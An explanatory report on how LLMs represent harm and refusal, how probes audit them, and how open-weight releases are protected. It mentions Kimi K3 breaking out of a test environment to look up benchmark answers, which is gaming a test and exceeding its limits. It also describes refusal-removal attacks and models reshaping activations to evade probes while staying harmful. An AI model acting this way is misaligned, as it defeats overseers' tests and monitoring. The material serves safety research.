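Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things. They gave the model harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to reply "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

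The first result is the stronger evidence. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that when a model says "No" here, it is answering the question rather than refusing it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may mainly make a model produce words typical of refusals. "No" is such a word, so the direction might have kept the reply at "No" however the model interpreted the request.

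Models that have already lost their refusals provide a more direct test. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, studied 12 small models: a base version, a chat version and a version stripped of refusals from each of four families. A direction fitted on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests separated the two kinds with a mean AUROC of 0.982, and the stripped versions scored within 0.003 of the chat versions. In the chat models, this harm direction lay about 73 degrees from the refusal direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar result for moral content. After the refusal direction was erased, probes for moral content were still 100 percent accurate in an OLMo, a Qwen and a Llama model, although refusals disappeared in the OLMo and Qwen models and fell by about half in the Llama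 model.

But the harm and refusal signals aren't independent. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), researchers erased a harm direction in a Llama and an OLMo model, and both then refused far fewer of 200 disguised harmful requests. Recognising harm doesn't guarantee a refusal, though. *SafeDepth* (2026) describes a model in which a probe could read harm midway through the network with an AUROC of 0.946, yet of 200 harmful requests, 62 registered as dangerous and still got a harmful answer. Refusal thus seems to depend partly on the harm signal, but not the other way round, so someone who erases refusal can leave the harm signal intact.

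Some harm directions may also measure something simpler than harm, such as how a request ends. In Llorente-Saguer's data, harmful requests from one source all ended in a full stop and most harmless ones did not, so punctuation alone would have separated them almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed that punctuation before fitting. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that in 71 of 75 training runs, the last token of the instruction explained the scores along a harm direction read at that token.

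Mishra and colleagues nevertheless found some sign that the models represent a judgement about a request beyond its wording. With 2,000 labelled examples of each kind, a linear probe at the end of the request ranked persuasively worded harmful requests better than a text classifier trained on the same examples. The probe's AUROC was higher in all 15 models, typically by 0.11.

### What a defence hides, and from whom

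INSEP shows that the second step of the argument can fail. In the small Llama model that Brugere and colleagues defended, the difference in means no longer separated the two groups, but the best linear direction still did. To see how both can be true, suppose three harmful requests have activations (1, 0), (4, 3) and (7, 6), and three harmless ones have (0, 0), (3, 3) and (6, 6). The difference in means is (1, 0). The harmful requests score 1, 4 and 7 along that direction and the harmless ones score 0, 3 and 6, so the groups overlap. But subtracting each activation's second number from its first gives 1 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one, and a probe trained on labelled examples would find that rule.

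The example covers only reading a direction. Whether removing one fails depends on what the later layers use to decide whether to refuse. The INSEP result is also less reassuring for auditors than it looks, because the direction that still works probably reflects the wording of the request, which an auditor could read without a probe.

Hiding the signal from every probe would defeat the developer's purpose. LEACE provably prevents every linear classifier from detecting a chosen concept, but Brugere and colleagues expect that it would also stop the model from refusing.

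Defences are more likely to break probes that auditors bring from other models than probes trained on the defended model. In the toy model, the decoy widens the gap between refused and answered requests, so a newly trained probe would separate them more easily. But the decoy also distorts the angles that Bakker and Louizos's portable probes rely on. For instance, the angle between the two refused requests shrinks from 28 to 4 degrees.

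Ordinary training can have a similar effect. In Gemma 3, Llorente-Saguer found a 73-degree angle between the harm directions of the base and chat models. The base model's direction still reached an AUROC of 0.922 on the chat model, only 0.057 below the chat model's own. With false alarms held to 1 percent, however, it caught 17.5 percent of harmful requests, compared with 75.1 percent for the chat model's direction. If 100 of 100,000 requests were harmful, either direction would raise about 1,000 false alarms, but the chat model's would catch 75 harmful requests and the base model's 17 or 18. In the other three families, the angle was 17 to 39 degrees and the catch rate fell by at most 7 percentage points. Removing refusal from a chat model did less damage, lowering the AUROC of its original harm direction by at most 0.003, so a host could probably keep using that direction to rank requests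 after checking the cut-off.

Less standard representations would make probes less portable between models, which would mostly mean more time and labelling for auditors. This would affect lie detection more than harm detection. An auditor can reuse the same labelled requests to fit a new harm probe for each model, because whether a request is harmful depends on its text. Whether a model is lying, or about to get an answer wrong, depends on the model, so the auditor has to collect new labels each time.

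### Training against probes

A developer can also change a model's representations by training it to lower a probe's score. Critics fear that the model will learn to evade the probe and keep the bad behaviour, which would leave auditors worse off. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests whether this happens for harmfulness and dishonesty. The harmfulness experiments used an early version of Mistral 7B with little safety training and a copy of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. The honesty experiments used Qwen 3 14B.

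At each step, the model writes replies, a probe scores every token, and training reduces

average of max(0, 1 + z) + β · drift

Here z is a token's score, which is positive when the probe detects harm or dishonesty. A token adds nothing to the first term if its score is −1 or lower. The drift term grows as the model's answers to ordinary requests move away from the original model's, and β sets that term's weight.

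With a fixed probe, a model can satisfy this formula without behaving better. Suppose harmful replies score 2 and harmless ones −2. If training shifts the activations so that every score falls by 3, the first term drops to zero, but the replies are as harmful as before. Something similar happened in practice, where the probe's part of the loss fell to zero while harm stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. A new probe could still distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones, because the activations for both had shifted together.

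The researchers therefore also tried updating the probe after every step so it followed the model's changing activations. The table gives results for a single linear probe and for a set of 16 probes. Lower harm scores and higher honesty scores are better.

| Model | Measure | Before training | One updated probe | 16 updated probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Harm | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
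| Mistral 7B | AUROC of a new probe | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3 8B, stripped | Harm | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B, stripped | AUROC of a new probe | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Honesty | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 14B | AUROC of a new probe | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Behaviour improved, and new probes that the researchers trained afterwards worked almost as well as on the original models. Old probes may have worked less well. In the harmfulness experiments, the updated probes turned by up to about 90 degrees during training. If the activations in each of the two groups were spread equally in all directions, a probe at right angles to the new direction could not tell the groups apart. An auditor using an old probe could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had become unreadable.

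The harmfulness models also resisted refusal removal. Their harm scores changed by between −0.03 and +0.07 under an attack that raised the score of the ordinary Llama 3 8B chat model from 0.09 to 0.76. This probably overstates their robustness, because at most 1 percent of their replies to harmful requests were explicit refusals, which left the attack little to remove. Many of their other replies changed the subject, including one that answered a request about making a bomb with a recipe for chicken fajitas, and many were garbled, especially in Mistral.

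The protection was also fragile. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the harm score of the Llama model trained with 16 probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the ordinary chat model's score stayed at about 0.12.

However, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026), whom Brugere and colleagues cite, showed more generally that it is possible to reshape activations to evade internal monitors without changing the model's behaviour. This is compatible with the probe study's result, because nobody in that study trained the models to defeat the new probes that tested them at the end. The probe study is therefore encouraging for developers who want their models to stay readable, but offers little reassurance about someone who wants a bad model to pass an audit.

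### Robust, useful and correctable

Auditing also has a practical purpose, which is to let someone fix what the audit finds. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, propose three criteria for safety training that include this one:

- Refusal should be distributed, so that it doesn't depend on a few components.
- Safety should be separable from usefulness, so that steering a model towards safety leaves its abilities intact.
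- Safety should be correctable through small, local edits.

The experiment compared three training methods on each of three base models. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good answers. The second method adds written reasoning about why a request is safe or harmful. The third, ORPO, is a form of preference training that shows the model a better and a worse answer to each request. Each table cell gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, then the share of harmless but alarming requests that the model refused.

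| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.3% / 59.6% | 31.0% / 36.0% | 7.4% / 62.4% |
| With reasoning | 6.7% / 42.8% | 7.9% / 0.8% | 4.3% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% / 34.4% | 0.0% / 31.6% | 3.8% / 32.0% |

None of the methods met all three criteria. The conflict is clearest in Gemma with ORPO, which blocked every harmful request in this test and whose refusals depended on many components about equally. But it also refused 31.6 percent of the harmless requests, and steering a single component didn't correct this. Shifting whole layers worked better, lowering needless refusals from 31.2 to 20.4 percent. Refusal that is spread out is hard to repair with a small edit, perhaps for the same reason that it is hard to remove with one.

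Llama failed on separability. When the model had been trained with supervised fine-tuning, steering it towards refusal reduced its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 35.5 percent to zero. When it had been trained with reasoning, accuracy fell from 31.5 to 4.0 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the model had stopped giving usable answers.

The case against Gemma trained with reasoning is weaker. It refused only 0.8 percent of harmless requests, and steering cut successful attacks by up to 18.8 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues object that reasoning makes the model more expensive to run, which isn't one of their criteria. Better objections, based on their measurements, are that the model's refusals depended unevenly on a few components and that it scored 40 to 44 percent on the multiple-choice test, compared with 53 to 55 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

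The result covers three methods and models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, so it doesn't prove that the criteria conflict in principle. The criteria also don't include readability. A probe can add up a signal from thousands of numbers, so a distributed signal may be hard to edit but still easy to read.

### Three ways to organise auditing

Developers could respond to the trade-off in at least three ways.

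| Option | Who can audit | What someone with the weights can still learn | Missing experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common, legible representation | Anyone with the weights, using shared probes | Everything the auditors can, including how to evade the shared probes | Train several models towards one representation of harm, then test whether probes transfer better and removal gets easier |
| Model-specific representations, with audit tools for trusted evaluators | The chosen evaluators; others have to build their own tools | Probably most of what the tools reveal, by training new probes | Give one team the tools and another only the weights, then compare the time and labels each needs |
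| Dispersed refusal with a separate harm signal | Anyone with the weights and labelled requests | Where the harm signal is, and whether erasing it weakens refusal | Train a model for both properties, then let attackers target the harm signal |

A common representation would help small companies and independent researchers most, because they can't afford to build tools for every model. It would help attackers little, since they can already use the common recipe to find a usable direction in most undefended models. It would become a bigger drawback if defences improved, because developers who had committed to it might be unable to adopt defences that change it.

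The second option depends on keeping the tools secret, but secrecy protects little once the weights are public. An attacker who can record activations, as Muhamed and colleagues assume, can also train probes, and Llorente-Saguer needed only 200 labelled requests. A developer could withhold other things, such as training records or test questions about rare dangers, but these are also useful with standard representations. If a customer's fine-tuning changes the model's directions, the evaluators would also need new tools for a version that the developer may never see.

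Dispersing refusal while preserving a harm signal is the most attractive option in theory, because auditors could still read the signal but attackers could no longer exploit it. However, a harm signal is useful to a monitor mainly if the model relies on it. If refusal depends on the signal, an attacker can erase the signal to weaken refusal, as in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*. If refusal doesn't depend on it, the probe may detect little more than the wording of the request. Mishra and colleagues looked for a middle ground by applying one monitor at each layer, at two positions in the prompt. They found no layer where the monitor was both largely independent of the model's decision and better than the model's refusals at catching harmful requests.

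Erasing the harm signal might damage a model's other abilities if the model also used that signal for something besides refusal, such as understanding what a request is about. INSEP doesn't aim for this, since its training formula rewards the right behaviour and overlap between the groups, but not readability. Developers could add a term that rewards a readable harm signal. *HARC* (2026) instead couples the harmfulness and refusal directions to make safety training more robust. That may help a model act on the harm it recognises, but it would also tie the monitor's signal more closely to the one that attackers try to remove.

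### Measuring both sides on the same models

The most important missing experiment would test the same defended models for both resistance to removal and probe transfer. Two studies come close. Brugere and colleagues attacked a defended model and fitted a new linear classifier to it, and the study of training against probes did much the same with its own models. Both show that a model can resist the common removal method while a new probe still works. Neither reports whether a probe trained on an undefended model from another family would work on the defended one.

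Such an experiment could take several families of models, defend each with INSEP, decoys and longer refusals, and keep undefended copies for comparison. On every model, researchers would measure:

- how often several removal attacks succeed, counting only coherent answers;
- how well a probe from other models detects harmful requests and lies;
- how many new labels a fresh probe needs to do equally well;
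- how both probes compare with a text classifier when false alarms are rare.

If transferred probes kept working on models that resist removal, the suspected trade-off would largely disappear. If they failed but fresh probes worked with a few hundred labels, the defended models would take more work to audit. Resistance to removal would deprive auditors of the benefit of looking inside the model only if fresh probes also failed, or did no better than reading the text.

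## What can protect open-weight releases if refusals can be removed?

Several protections work however a model represents refusal, and whether or not its refusal direction resembles those of other models. They suit different harms.

| Measure | Harms it suits best | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Those that need specialised knowledge, such as biological weapons | People who can supply the missing knowledge |
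| Tampering tests before release | Severe ones that depend on measurable abilities, such as cyberattacks | A developer who skips the tests or ignores the results |
| Staged release | Cyberattacks, because defenders can fix flaws during the delay | Anyone willing to wait |
| Hosting rules | Casual misuse, such as harassment and sexual images | People who have a copy or know another source |
| Hardening the targets | Those that need vulnerable software or a supplier's materials | Attackers who find an unprotected target |

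### Leaving less to unlock

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which a model first learns. Refusal training only teaches the model to withhold such material. If filtering works, someone who removes the refusals gets a model that tries to answer dangerous requests but lacks the information to do so.

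*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested data filtering by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on everything. A keyword search flagged about 8 percent of documents for containing terms typical of research on dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents. For the last phase of training, a milder version used a small classifier to recheck them and restore the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model.

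The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test, compared with 25 percent for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored about the same as chance in that format, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't noticeably fall.

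The filtered models also withstood far more tampering than models with other safeguards. After O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, they still had much less knowledge of it than the unfiltered model. The team also protected an unfiltered model with representation rerouting, one of the defences that INSEP's designers had compared with their own. Fine-tuning quickly removed that protection, even when the text came from Wikipedia and was unrelated to biology. The filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge from the same text.

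Even so, the heaviest attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that thousands of fine-tuning steps may cost only tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how much the need to find suitable training text hinders attackers. Filtering therefore protects best where the knowledge it removes is hard to find.

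Data filtering protects least when a user can give the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the summaries. Adding representation rerouting prevented this, but no defence the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. In 2025 they thought this weakness mattered little, because a person with a search engine could read the same papers without a model.

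The lead author has since changed his mind. In a forum post from autumn 2026, O'Brien (2026) says filtering alone is insufficient for open models and worries that the paper was too optimistic. The earlier argument assumed a chatbot that repeats what it finds. O'Brien already knows how to program, yet AI agents now help him a great deal with programming. By the same logic, an agent that can read a paper and act on it could help even an expert who already has that paper.

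Another objection, from a reader in the discussion of the original study, is that a clever enough model might work out the missing knowledge from ordinary chemistry and physics. Testing models with factual questions can't rule this out, and the models in the study were small and had no chat training. The objection will become stronger as models get better at reasoning.

Filtering also works much better against some harms than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that it works for whole areas of science, but not for narrow topics or simple tendencies such as toxic language. It was ineffective in one attempt on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Writing a scam message or a threat takes little more than fluency, which no developer wants to remove. Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much the same skills.

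In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried filtering hacking material out of the training data for its Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data but kept general programming tasks. It then tested the model and a version trained without the cuts on exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores of two other open models.

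| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts undid about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor. But without them, it would have overtaken DeepSeek's model. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending the frontier of cyber ability with an open release, and by this measure it succeeded. The release seems to add little risk beyond that of the open models people could already use.

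This filtering was weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is Kimi K3 with further training, so it started with whatever K3 had learned. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had traced the hacking ability to security material in general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both. Nobody has published a comparable test on a large model that never saw such material, so it is unclear whether a developer can filter out hacking ability and still have a model that programs well.

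### Testing the worst case before release

Ordinary safety tests examine a model as its developer made it, but in a tampering test, evaluators first weaken the safeguards, as an attacker would. The test can measure how easily the safeguards come off, or what the model can do without them.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily refusals can be removed, using nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Eight were kinds of fine-tuning, on harmful or harmless data, and the ninth disturbed the model's internal states. None of the nine deletes a refusal direction, so the results indicate what an attacker could still do if a developer blocked that common method.

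For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score on an academic test by no more than 10 percent. Without that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen 3 8B under one attack scored 18 percent on the test, down from 59 percent. That version complied with requests but was probably too damaged to be much help. A judge then scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were.

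Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, and those with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defence scored 0.86 to 0.90. Larger size didn't help either. In a smaller trial, the same attack brought the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

Five of the 21 models had built-in defences, including ReFAT. TAR, the most resistant of the five, lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with an ordinary Llama 3 8B, but its academic score had dropped from about 45 to 18 percent before anyone attacked it. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks.

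Some defences did better against weak attacks. When fine-tuning was brief and used only a small amount of harmful data, a well-tuned defence cut Qwen 3 8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could protect a company that fine-tunes a model without noticing a few bad examples in its data, but it wouldn't stop someone trying to remove the safeguards.

If every model fails a pass-or-fail test of whether its refusals can be removed, the test is little help in deciding whether to release a particular one. Developers learn more by measuring what the model could do without its refusals. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained copies of it to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and at hacking. The copies did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its high-risk level. In biology, they were at most slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI counted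 these results in favour of release.

As of 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Other developers may run such tests privately, but outsiders can't check unpublished results. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, includes deliberate retraining for harm among the tests that open models need before release.

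Tech Against Terrorism, whose pilot found that two models with their refusals removed complied with nearly every request, wants developers to test how well safeguards resist removal. Such tests are still useful despite the *TamperBench* results, but those results suggest that the tests should measure how hard the safeguards are to remove instead of giving a pass or fail. A model whose safeguards take an expert a month to remove is safer than one whose safeguards take a beginner ten minutes. Researchers would first have to agree on a unit, since existing studies measure difficulty in training steps, tokens, computation or effort.

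No test before release can guarantee that an open-weight model will remain safe. People may later combine the model with better tools or training methods, and the developer can't recall it if a new test gives a worse result.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can offer a model as a service before publishing the weights. In the meantime, the developer can watch how people use the model, let outsiders test it and change its plans.

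Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* that it did so because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), trusted partners got access first, and Z.ai opened a service that scans code for flaws. A researcher at Concordia AI, which has written a risk framework with Z.ai, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay.

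The two weeks did little to improve the safeguards. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three protections: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights, so anyone who runs the model privately can leave out the other two. Anthropic's testers later got past the model's safeguards in most of their attempts.

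A delay can help the people whose software the model might attack more. Fasano and colleagues say that when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The defenders had over four months before the weights of a comparable open model appeared. Z.ai's two-week delay lengthened that head start by about an eighth. That is enough time to fix an urgent flaw in a browser, but many organisations take longer just to install updates.

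Outsiders can test a model between its launch and the release of its weights, as they did with Moonshot's Kimi K3. The company launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that the British and American institutes ran in between. The institutes rated the model well below the most capable closed ones. On 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its choice, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. However, the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber work.

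Moonshot then released the weights. The modest test results made the release easier to defend than the weak safeguards did, but 11 days is too short to find everything. Constantin writes that the model drew scrutiny in August because it had broken out of a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

Developers could also add stages between offering a model as a service and releasing it fully. Casper and colleagues discuss keeping a few of a model's layers on the developer's server, so that users can't run the whole model on their own. This would preserve some oversight, but it slows the model down, and nobody yet knows how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers of a large model.

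Staged release helps most with harms that people can prepare for quickly. Developing a vaccine or introducing a new rule for laboratories takes far longer than any release delay developers have tried.

### Hosting rules and the case for unrestricted models

Most people get stripped models from a website, so the website can make them harder to find. Hugging Face has a content policy and sometimes enforces it. Stokel-Walker reports that the site removed one model in October 2026, when it hosted thousands of stripped models.

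Casper and colleagues note that such platforms struggle to identify models that break their rules. An uploader can avoid telltale labels, and nobody can test every new model by hand. Researchers have developed methods to infer from a model's weights alone which model it was derived from. A platform could use them to recognise a forbidden model re-uploaded under another name. The platform would still have to prompt the model to find out whether it refuses anything.

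Downloads are concentrated among a few providers, so a platform could considerably reduce casual use by removing a small number of popular models. That would help mainly against harassment, sexual images of real people and impulsive requests for dangerous help, where a small obstacle may be enough to stop someone. It wouldn't affect existing copies, and a determined user could go to another site or remove a model's refusals at home.

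Whether platforms should do this depends on how much good the same models do. The software developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann argues for unrestricted models, and there are good reasons for that position. Ordinary models refuse many harmless requests, security testers and extremism researchers need answers that a cautious model withholds, and people who run software on their own computers usually expect to decide what it does. Andy Arditi, who led the 2024 refusal study, has said he is ambivalent about the matter.

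The case for access is strong for models that add little to what a search engine provides, as most models on these sites do. It is weaker for the few that can build complete exploits or give expert help with biology, because one person misusing them can harm many people who had no say. A platform could judge models with refusals removed by what the underlying model can do. It might leave small ones unrestricted and ask for identification before anyone downloads the most capable. O'Brien, despite his warnings about filtering, hopes that open models survive because independent safety researchers need them, and such a rule would still give researchers access.

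### What governments require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 exempts developers from some documentation duties when they publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence. The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then carry out adversarial tests and reduce the risks it finds, however it distributes the model. The Act doesn't mention refusal removal, so how well it protects against it depends largely on whether regulators expect those tests to include tampering.

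No US federal law requires developers to test for tampering or get permission before they publish weights. CAISI can examine a model and publish its findings, as it did with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but the developer decides whether to release the weights.

China's choices may matter more, since Chinese companies make the open models that cause the most concern about hacking. AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 the government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that discover vulnerabilities. The draft was still open for comment later that month. If the final rules treat a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills as such a tool, publishing its weights could count as an export. If the rules cover only specialised products, a model like GLM-5.3 might not be covered.

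Governments can influence future releases much more than past ones. Even a strict rule adopted in all three places would leave the current models in circulation, and developers could still release new ones from any country without such a rule.

### Hardening the targets

Another approach is to assume that some people will have capable models without refusals, and to make their attacks less likely to work. Bengio and colleagues call this societal resilience. They made it a separate priority in 2026 because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough.

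In computer security, defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. According to Bengio and colleagues, new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. Once a system's owner has fixed a flaw, attackers can't exploit it, however many of them have a capable model. One commenter under O'Brien's posts argues that current models favour defenders who make an effort, because finding and patching a flaw is easier than building a working exploit, but adds that most attacks hit systems that nobody is seriously trying to secure. Better models could therefore make well-run companies safer while leaving a small hospital with old software worse off.

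To guard against biological weapons, suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA. This works the same way whether the customer got help from a model with its refusals removed, a closed model or a textbook. It also covers the main gap in filtering training data, since someone who gives a model the missing knowledge still needs the materials.

Some harms, such as fake sexual images, involve few systems that defenders could make more secure. Bengio and colleagues think that technical defenses against these images, including data filters and detection tools, are comparatively mature, and that the main difficulty is getting companies to adopt common standards. When a model encourages a lonely person to commit violence, there is no software flaw to patch and no supplier to check, so protection depends on the people around that person.

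A developer pays for filtering and testing, but hospitals, software maintainers and DNA suppliers pay for most of the hardening against a model they didn't release. That is a reason for governments or developers to help fund this work, particularly for the volunteers who maintain widely used software.
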